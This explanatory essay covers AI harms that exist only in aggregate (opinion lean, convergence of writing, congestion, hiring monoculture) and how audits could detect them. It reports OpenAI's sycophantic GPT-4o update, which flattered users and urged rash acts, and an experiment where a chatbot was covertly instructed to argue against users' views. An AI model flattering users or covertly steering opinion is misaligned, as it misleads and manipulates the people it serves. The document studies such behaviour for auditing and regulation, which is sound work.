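# Regulating AI harms that arise only in aggregate

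## What is a harm that exists only in aggregate?

An aggregate harm is damage that arises only from many outputs together, each of which would be acceptable alone. An output is one thing a generative AI system produces, such as an answer, an image or a song. Air pollution is similar, in that the exhaust of a million cars makes smog even though no single car noticeably affects a city's air.

Suppose people ask an AI assistant whether their country should lower the voting age to sixteen. Each answer sets out both sides, gets the facts right and recommends nothing, but gives slightly more room to one side. An even-handed assistant would favour each side half the time, but this one favours the change in 51 answers out of 100. Nobody could object to any single answer, since a fair-minded teacher might have written the same thing. But if the assistant answers the question 100 million times during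 a referendum campaign, two million more answers will lean towards yes than towards no.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, raised a similar worry in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024, writing that automated systems that talk with millions of people could subtly manipulate a society's values and even influence its politics. Kolt offered this as a possibility and gave no measurements. It is also not obvious that a shift in opinion is a harm, because people change one another's minds all the time and this isn't usually considered harmful. The objection in the voting-age case is that an accident of one firm's training, which no reader could see, pushed everyone in the same direction.

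### Ambient level, baseline and source

The firm that trains a model and offers it to others is the developer. Two further terms come from pollution control. The ambient level is the total concentration of something in the shared environment, whoever caused it. For a river, that might be milligrams of nitrate per litre. For the voting-age question, it would be the overall slant of everything the public reads and hears, including from newspapers, relatives and the assistant. The baseline is what the ambient level would have been without the AI outputs in question. If the slant would have been 53 to 47 in favour without the assistant and is now 54 to 46, the assistant accounts for one point. Nobody can observe the campaign that would have taken place without the assistant, so the baseline is always an estimate.

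Regulators also distinguish between point and nonpoint sources of pollution. A point source has an identifiable outlet that an inspector can measure, such as a factory pipe. A nonpoint source releases pollution by diffuse paths from many places, as when rain washes fertiliser off fields. Many lakes suffer from both. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, described lakes that slowly filled with nutrients as towns and factories added outfalls and as more water ran off housing developments, highways and farmland. Closing the outfalls would not have stopped the runoff. An AI model does not fit neatly into either category, because its answers leave through one company's servers, much like waste through a pipe, but then reach the public through countless essays, emails and conversations.

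### Five ways in which small effects combine

The simplest way such a harm can arise is by addition. In the voting-age case, the answers that lean yes and those that lean no largely cancel, leaving the surplus of two million on the yes side. If each of those reaches a different voter, and one in a hundred turns a no into a yes, the assistant has moved 20,000 votes. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and the true rate could be close to zero. The total effect is the number of outputs times their average effect, so half as many answers would have half the effect. Each answer contributes the same tiny share, and moral philosophers have long debated whether anyone does wrong by adding an amount too small to matter.

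A referendum has a threshold, so its outcome does not change smoothly as such effects add up. Each switched vote changes the gap between the two sides by two, so 20,000 switched votes overturn any lead of fewer than 40,000 for the other side. If the noes would otherwise have won by 60,000, the assistant would only have narrowed their margin, but if they would have won by 30,000, it would have changed the law. The assistant's lean and the number of answers are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how everyone else voted.

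Convergence is a loss of variety across people that occurs because many of them use the same or similar models. One example is web design by *vibe coding*, which means building software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary words. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that lay people who work this way may lack the expertise to judge the model's output or depart from it. A thousand bakeries might each get a good website and end up with nearly the same one. No single website contains a small part of this harm, because sameness is a relation between websites.

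Convergence also removes a protection that variety provides. Suppose 25 assistants shared the referendum audience equally, each with a one-point lean in a random direction. Most of the leans would cancel, and the typical overall lean would be about a fifth of a point (one divided by the square root of 25). With one dominant assistant, the full point remains. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it *monoculture* when one or a few models dominate and their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, itself a developer. They class monoculture among "diffusion effects", the aggregate results of wide deployment, and argue that rules aimed at one model at a time will not be enough to manage it.

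Congestion harms whoever has to read, check or sort what others submit. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, faced an early case after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. As Kolt recounts, people could generate enormous numbers of answers that looked reliable but were often wrong. The site could not vet them one by one, so it banned all AI-generated answers. The harm here is only partly aggregate, because a wrong answer is a bad output at any volume.

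A pure example would be delay at a planning office that can read 100 objections a day, where every objection is sincere, relevant and well written with an AI assistant's help. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and reading times are both random, the average time from arrival to decision is one divided by the spare capacity. At 90 objections a day, the spare capacity is ten, so a decision takes a tenth of a working day. At 99, only 10% more, it takes a whole day. At 100, the backlog grows without limit, and no official could identify the objection that caused it.

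Feedback works over a longer period. Some of what an assistant writes ends up on web pages that developers use to train later models. Readers may also phrase their next question in terms they learned from the last answer. Suppose each new version of the assistant adds a one-point lean and absorbs half the lean of the version before it. The lean grows from 1 point to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. In general, if each version adds a lean of *l* and absorbs a fraction *r* of the previous version's lean, the total approaches *l*/(1 − *r*). If *r* were nine tenths, one point would grow towards ten, and if *r* were one, the lean would never stop growing.

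*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "accumulative AI risk" for the risk from this kind of process, which builds up as a person's exchanges with AI repeat, persist and feed into later ones. The paper draws on research on media audiences, which has long treated people as actively choosing media, with their experiences shaping what they choose next. It focuses mainly on what happens to an individual user over time, and its case study covers sycophancy (flattering agreement), manipulation and loss of privacy. The effects of AI outputs can therefore accumulate within one person's life as well as across a population, and checking each reply separately would miss both.

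### Kahn's tyranny of small decisions

The idea of a harm that exists only in aggregate is decades older than generative AI. The economist Alfred Kahn described it in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), drawing on the closure of a railway. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story, the passenger line to Ithaca, New York, was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only way into town that worked in all weathers. People drove or flew when they could and took the train only when they could not. The railway did not earn enough and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the travellers whose choices had led to the closure. They had decided one trip at a time, and nobody had asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market responds with a large decision *X* equal to 100*x*, it does not follow that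 they would have voted for *X*. They can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

Odum applied Kahn's argument to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland as hundreds of small tracts were converted. No one planned the loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes if asked. That is a guess, and Kahn's argument always depends on a similar one, because the total counts as a failure only if people would have rejected it as a total.

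The AI case differs from Kahn's in a way that matters for regulation, because the 100 million answers come from one model and its developer could change the lean in all of them at once. Ithaca's travellers each decided separately, and nobody controlled their choices. But the developer has little reason to look for the lean. Kolt argues that firms building AI systems do not bear the diffuse harms those systems cause to society, and so have little incentive to install safeguards against them.

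### What the term leaves out

A harm exists only in aggregate if each output that contributes to it would pass review on its own. Scale alone is not enough. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine once in a million answers will do so about 100 times in 100 million. That is a serious problem, but not an aggregate harm, because any competent pharmacist would reject each of those 100 answers. The test is the same whether the harm falls on a person, a group or society at large, the three kinds of harm that the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes.

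Misinformation is a borderline case. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it as a potential externality, a harm to people outside the transaction, and notes that this harm is diffuse and hard to attribute to specific outputs, platforms or later decisions. Aggregate harms are also hard to attribute. But a false statement is defective by itself, so a checker with enough time could find it. In the voting-age case, even a checker with unlimited time who compared each answer with a rule would find nothing wrong.

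The term also leaves out the user who deliberately assembles a harmful result from harmless parts, because there somebody intends the whole.

### How experts rank damage to the information environment

Specialists worry about what AI is doing to the information people share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The risk closest to the voting-age example is "loss of consensus reality", which 21.6% of the experts put among the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. It ranked joint fourth with dangerous AI capabilities, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%)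 and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%).

It did not make the top five for severity. This may be partly because everyone could name any risk as a concern, while only experts in a given risk rated its severity. The severity scale may also have contributed. Its top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues concede that such thresholds are easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change. A slow harm could therefore score low even if it were large.

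The category is also a poor match for aggregate harm, so the 21.6% measures concern about a related but different problem. The survey defines the category as highly personalised AI-generated misinformation that creates filter bubbles, in which people see only what fits their existing beliefs. The voting-age assistant says nothing false and leans the same way for everyone. Convergence appears in a different category, on the devaluation of human effort, which mentions the homogenisation of culture in passing.

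The panel gave developers of general-purpose models and governments, regulators and standards bodies the highest responsibility for addressing most risks. The written comments on loss of consensus reality were more divided. One expert put the main burden on deployers, the organisations that build a model into a product or service, because they choose the distribution channels, defaults and ranking, and profit from engagement. Another thought the panel had misunderstood what developers of general-purpose AI can technically prevent. This expert attributed the confusion to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic being both developers and deployers, and thought they could act in their role as deployers, for instance by limiting access for vulnerable people.

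When many actors contribute to a harm, each can point to another who is better placed to act. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", where responsibility spread over many actors ends up with none of them. They think the disagreement over responsibility is largely normative. It depends on how much weight one gives to the nearest cause of a harm relative to more distant ones, which more data would not settle.

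## What evidence shows harmless outputs adding up to harm?

More data can help show whether acceptable outputs add up to harm in the first place. Congestion is fairly easy to observe, because a forum or a music service can count what people submit. The other effects are harder to observe. Researchers have mostly studied convergence in writing, since texts are easy to collect and compare. The best evidence on everyday influence over opinion comes from a single field experiment in 2026, and the largest study of employers that share screening software concerns an older kind of AI.

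### Convergence in writing

In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost zero for the most creative.

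The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it lay to the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of the whole range. Readers still preferred the individual assisted stories. However, the study used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and limited it to suggesting three-sentence ideas.

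The pattern is much stronger when newer models write the whole text. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five models from different companies the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, each of which several invited writers had answered. Of the main arguments in the 1,039 human essays, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% for the models. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wanted people to keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers took that position. In a comparison using 448 longer essays from *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% for the human writers and 18.4% for the models.

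The 3.4% figure measures how far the typical answers of five models agree and leaves out the variation within each, because Kim and colleagues sampled each model several times and then picked one representative argument for it. Editors who plan a debate also probably look for people who disagree, which would make the human essays more varied than ordinary opinion. When the researchers asked the models for varied essays, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. Even then, a typical model reproduced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together the five models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made, so they missed mainly rare arguments.

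Training may contribute to this. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two models trained on human preferences, the kind developers use to decide which answers to reward. All six tended to rate essays with common arguments above those with rare ones.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 55 of 100 people a chatbot to use as they liked while writing about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and only 27 people used it heavily, all by choice. People without a firm view may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, so it may not have caused all of the neutrality.

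A second test by the same team avoids that problem and uses newer models. Abdulhai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each draft. They then compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions. The students had made small changes in many different directions, while the models made large changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told only to fix the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the drawbacks persisted. A model's grammar edit changed this to say that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages. A careful author would object to that edit, so this is partly an ordinary defect and only partly an aggregate harm.

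The same team studied peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. An outside analysis had attributed about a fifth of the reviews to AI, and these gave scores one point higher on average than the others and put less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway, but if the models caused the difference, they are changing which research gets accepted.

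Convergence also depends on what people ask for. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rework 1,375 student essays under three sets of instructions, then compared the results with the originals and with essays the model wrote alone, 6,875 texts in all. Reworking reduced the variation in the essays' cohesion by 70–78%, but it increased the variation in how many perspectives they considered. With specific instructions, depth of argument also became more varied rather than less. No students took part in the rewriting, and they might reject some of the changes.

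### What 44 years of conference papers show

Effects found in experiments don't necessarily appear in published writing. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) examined all 14,262 papers they could obtain from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers, from 1982 to 2026. They found no general convergence. Adjusted for paper length, vocabulary was 18.9% more varied in 2024–2026 than in the previous three years.

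Their most direct test of convergence was the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. It stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. AI use doesn't explain this timing well, because the rise began three years before the first CHI papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT and ended in 2026, when such use was probably most common.

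The writing did change in other ways, with longer words and papers that were harder to read. The word "delve", a well-known sign of AI prose, became nine times as common between 2022 and 2024, then dropped below its old level by 2026, perhaps because authors had learned to delete it. The use of "underscore" kept rising. A field can evidently drift in one direction without its members becoming more alike, just as the voting-age assistant could push a varied public towards yes and leave it as varied as before.

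The long record also gives a better estimate of the baseline. Much of the shift towards longer words began around 2021, so a record starting in 2022 could easily have made AI look like the only cause. Kosch and colleagues think AI sped up a change that was already under way, but they couldn't separate AI's influence from the effect of the conference's rapid growth, which brought in many new authors. They measured wording, not ideas, so their result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding about arguments.

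### Which topics scientists study

Convergence can affect what people work on as well as how they write. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, January 2026). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and the scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards fields that already have plenty of data.

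Most of those papers used older techniques for sorting data or recognising images. The results for generative AI point the same way but are preliminary. The 4.63% figure compares samples of AI papers with samples of other papers. Because AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, science as a whole may have narrowed by much less.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They saw no such shift in early drug development. A plausible explanation is that AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, whereas many AI methods work only where data are already abundant.

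### When repeated use makes writers alike

The experiments mostly look at one text at a time. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically what would happen if people kept using an assistant and gradually picked up its habits. Each writer *i* has a preferred style *r*ᵢ, which describes how often they use particular words and constructions. The assistant has a style *q*. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how strongly writers feel pulled towards the assistant's style. With each use, a writer moves part of the way towards a mixture of the two styles, and eventually settles at

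(1 − *λ*)*r*ᵢ + *λq*.

The difference between any two writers' final styles is (1 − *λ*)(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), because *q* cancels out. If *λ* is 0.8, a fifth of their original difference remains, and if *λ* is 1, everyone writes like the assistant.

Suppose the developer then keeps retraining the assistant on what these people write. In the earlier voting-age example, this kind of feedback made the lean grow. Here it moves the style the writers converge on to an average of their own preferences. As long as the assistant influences them all equally, retraining doesn't bring them closer together, so a fifth of the difference between them still remains.

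Personalisation can preserve more of the difference. Let *ρ* be the share of each personal assistant's new training that comes from its own user's writing, while the rest comes from everyone's. The fraction of the difference that survives is then (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *ρλ*). With *λ* at 0.8, a fifth survives when *ρ* is 0, a third when *ρ* is one half, and all of it when *ρ* is 1. Partial personalisation therefore adds little protection, and an assistant that remembers its user's name and job but takes its style from the common pool would add almost none.

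Simulations of 100 writers gave similar results: diversity was about three times as high with full personalisation as with none. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the values of *λ* and *ρ* for illustration and did not estimate them from real writers, so the model shows how convergence could happen but does not predict how much to expect.

### Opinion

A single conversation with an AI model can change people's political views. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and those with the leading models of the time moved people by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

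An effect like that may not scale with the number of conversations people have with chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

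For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to do this at most once per session, and only when the argument fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

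Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by one percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero), and the overt conversation shifted it by 21.

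One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on work, money and AI, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics of conversation, and the share rose to 60%. Elections come up even less often. The paper cites an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The voting-age example's assumption of 100 million answers to one political question therefore looks high.

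Adjusting for people who never received the argument doubles the covert effect to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the overt one, so rarity explains only part of the difference. A passing remark is also weaker than a debate. The median covert conversation had 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the median overt one. The influence may also fade quickly. The effect was 0.099 among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week, but these groups were not random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

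These results count against the idea that small effects simply add up. If the effects of covert remarks added up, users' views should have shifted further as the weeks passed, and users who heard more remarks should have shifted more. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the shift. The third of users whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to persuade them averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

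The comparison between heavy and light exposure is weaker than it looks, however, because both doses were small. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the most exposed third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the least exposed third. That is roughly the size of the overall effect, which was barely detectable in the full sample. The experiment therefore can't exclude slow accumulation at that rate, but it does exclude the very large totals from multiplying survey results, since even the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.069, is less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

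A side experiment in the same project is closer to the voting-age case, where people raise the subject themselves. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced or a favourable account. The favourable account moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That slant was deliberate and probably far stronger than 51 to 49. But the result suggests that a lean can have a lasting effect when people raise the topic, and that its effect in everyday use depends mostly on how often they do.

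The covert group was also more suspicious of its chatbot than people who had the ordinary one. They rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company trying harder to persuade would be easier to catch and would risk losing customers. Users' suspicion offers less protection against an accidental lean in answers that set out both sides, because users have less to notice.

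Velez and colleagues warn that AI persuasion could matter in a close election even if its effects are as small as those they found. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a model trained to persuade might have larger effects.

### Employers that turn away the same people

If employers use the same or similar software to screen applicants, they may all reject the same person, shutting them out of a whole line of work even though each decision looked reasonable. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied this with records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and software for each position compared their play with that of current employees. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between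 2018 and 2022.

Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% for all ten. It recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average, so if the ten decisions had been independent, it would have recommended rejecting only about one applicant in 6,000 for all ten. This figure is rough because rejection rates differ between positions. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that people would have to apply for 25 positions before the share rejected for all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

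Part of this follows automatically, since 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Some applicants may also have suited fewer jobs. But when the researchers simulated every applicant applying for every job, each was recommended by at least one model. They did not test whether the games predict performance at work.

These were purpose-built classifiers, not the language models behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a market in which firms use language models to rank applicants and each accepts about a quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, every firm would reject about 0.3% of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, that share rose to around 20%. Buying from different suppliers would therefore not make employers' decisions independent. However, the simulation gave every firm the same job description and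 ignored whether applicants suited the job, so some of that 20% may have been rightly rejected.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared hiring software leaves more people without work. If 15 people apply for ten jobs, five will miss out whichever software the firms use. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next must choose from those who remain, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. On this view, a shared algorithm affects who misses out but not how many people do. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it does less to address the harm to someone whose applications never reach a human reader. It also assumes that firms turn to other candidates when their favourites are taken. In practice, they might all pursue the same few people and leave posts empty.

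### From measured change to harm

Hiring comes closest to demonstrated harm, because people lose opportunities. The pymetrics data also show a kind of harm that US employment law already recognises. Officials may investigate when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group and chance is an unlikely explanation. Bommasani and colleagues found such a gap against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. A single rejection would not reveal the gap, and neither would pooling all positions, because the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, which passes the four-fifths test.

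The convergence studies measured variety, and less variety doesn't obviously leave anyone worse off. Inoshita and colleagues point out that cohesion may have become more uniform simply because weak essays improved, and Kim and colleagues warn that a distinctive argument is not necessarily a better one. Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment did say more often that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. But that loss falls on the writer, who can stop using the chatbot.

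Thejaswi and colleagues show when convergence would also harm other people. In a second version of their model, writers choose how far to conform. They weigh *b*, the reward for writing in the standard style, against *c*, the cost of giving up their own, and *θ*, the value of standing out from others. If all writers are alike and *b* is more than twice *θ*, each chooses

*λ* = (*b* − *θ*)/(*b* − *θ* + *c*),

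while the group as a whole would do best with

*λ* = (*b* − 2*θ*)/(*b* − 2*θ* + *c*).

The second *θ* accounts for the fact that a distinctive writer also makes everyone else more distinctive, a benefit writers ignore when deciding for themselves. If *b* is 3 and both *c* and *θ* are 1, writers choose a *λ* of two thirds when one half would be best for all. If *θ* is zero, the two formulas agree, and convergence is just useful standardisation, however similar everyone's writing becomes. Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate *θ*, and counting shared phrases or repeated arguments would not measure it.

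## Why do ordinary audits miss these harms, and what would catch them?

Whether an auditor finds an aggregate harm depends on what the auditor measures. An output audit checks single outputs against a rule, such as a ban on recommending a dangerous dose. A distribution audit checks the statistical pattern across many outputs of one model, for example how often its answers favor yes. A population study measures effects on people or institutions and may not examine the outputs.

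Output audits are good at finding defective answers, and checking more answers makes rare defects easier to find. But they would never find the voting-age assistant's lean.

A distribution audit could find that lean but couldn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. It would also miss convergence between models, because an auditor who looked at only one of the five models in Kim and colleagues' study would not have known that the other four made much the same arguments. It wouldn't reveal congestion either, because a planning office's backlog depends on how many objections arrive, not on what they have in common.

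A population study can show that opinions moved or a queue grew, but often not why. Kosch and colleagues, for example, couldn't separate AI's influence on conference papers from that of the conference's growth. Randomly assigning who gets the AI solves this problem, but people without AI become harder to find as its use spreads. Assisted people may also pass their new opinions on to unassisted ones, in which case both groups shift and the difference between them understates the effect.

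### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose an even-handed assistant leans towards yes in 50% of its answers, and an update raises this to 50.5%. An auditor who checked 1,000 answers would expect 505 to lean yes instead of 500, but luck alone typically moves that count by about 16. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, which they call 80% power. The number of answers needed is then roughly

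*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²,

where *p* is the share of answers that lean yes and *δ* is the shift. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p* at one half and *δ* at 0.005, the auditor needs 78,400 answers. Over 100 million answers, the same shift would produce 500,000 extra ones leaning yes. Because *δ* is squared, a full-point lean would need only a quarter as many, 19,600.

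Software can collect and grade that many answers, but grading them accurately is harder. If the software mislabels balanced answers as yes-leaning slightly more often than as no-leaning, that error alone could create half a point of apparent lean, and a larger sample would not remove it. The test questions also have to resemble what users really ask.

The auditor must also know which topic to test. Testing 1,000 topics at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if the assistant were perfectly balanced on all of them. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor would have to raise the sample to about 240,000 answers per topic, or 240 million in total.

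Comparing two versions of a model is much cheaper if the auditor gives both the same prompts. With separate random samples, the auditor would need 156,800 answers from each version, since luck affects both. With the same prompts, only the answers whose lean changes matter. If *ψ* is the share that change in either direction, the number of prompts needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ψ* − *δ*²)/*δ*².

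Suppose the update turns 1.25% of answers from no to yes and 0.75% from yes to no. The net shift is still half a percentage point, but *ψ*, the share of answers that change, is only 2%, so about 6,300 prompts are enough. The test then needs about 12,500 answers instead of 313,600.

The saving depends on the model's consistency, and chatbots often answer the same question differently each time. If every answer were equally likely to lean either way, half the pairs would differ by chance, and the auditor would again need 156,800 prompts. The comparison also detects only changes, so it would miss a lean that both versions share. Developers could catch a slow drift by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

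### How many people a population study needs

In a population study that compares two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.034, the size of the covert persuasion effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment, would take about 13,600 people per group. An effect of 0.36, like that of the overt conversation, would take about 120.

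Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking people for their opinions at the start and adjusting for the answers. This multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. If *r* is 0.9, the 13,600 falls to about 2,600. Even so, following thousands of people for weeks is too slow before every update. Distribution audits are quick enough for that, and occasional population studies could show which leans are worth looking for.

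### The GPT-4o update

A model can do well on many tests and still behave badly if none of them measures the behaviour that causes harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

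Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and personality, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with expert staff. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but no test in the release process tracked it. OpenAI released the update, saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it the next day.

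A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery can raise that score. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the human testers.

OpenAI had also checked each change in the update separately. The changes included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, adjustments to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company, which then had 500 million weekly users, said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered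 how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The harm was only partly aggregate, because a careful reader would reject a single answer that urged someone into a rash decision. But mild praise for one business plan is unobjectionable, and only a comparison across many conversations would show that the model praised nearly every plan. An auditor could present the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It had noticed this problem within days because the change was conspicuous, but a half-point lean would not be.

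### Systems that count as low-risk

Developers may have little reason to run such tests unless a rule requires them. Many rules set requirements for a system according to the danger it poses by itself, as the EU's AI Act does with its risk tiers. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects that a system's risk depends on how people, firms and other systems interact with it, so it is not a fixed property of the system. Firms may also redesign products to fit a lower risk category without making them safer.

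*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) applies a similar criticism to systems below the AI Act's thresholds, such as recommendation feeds, predictive text and everyday assistants. Šucha compares them to lead, which people once considered safe in small amounts. Each system may be harmless alone, but together they might change how people think, feel and decide.

To make this idea testable, Šucha describes a person's exposure along five dimensions: how often they use AI systems, for how long, at what stage of life, how many different systems they use, and how strongly those systems shape their thinking. A child who talks to three personalised assistants every day would score higher than an adult who occasionally uses one to check spelling.

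Šucha then distinguishes three models of accumulation. In the additive model, the total effect is the sum of the separate effects. In the synergistic model, the systems reinforce one another, so the total is larger than the sum. In the threshold model, almost nothing happens until exposure reaches a critical level, and then the effect appears abruptly. Reviewing systems one by one works worst in the threshold model. If ten systems each supply a fifth of the critical exposure, each passes review, but a person who uses all ten receives twice the critical amount.

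The paper separates documented findings from conjecture in five areas and names results that would weaken each conjecture:

| Area | Documented | Conjecture | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | People who often use several media at once are slightly more distractible | Whole populations lose sustained attention | Long-term studies find no change beyond people's existing traits |
| Emotion | Technology use has small associations with teenagers' wellbeing; some people rely on AI companions | People get worse at managing emotions unaided | Heavy users show no decline over time |
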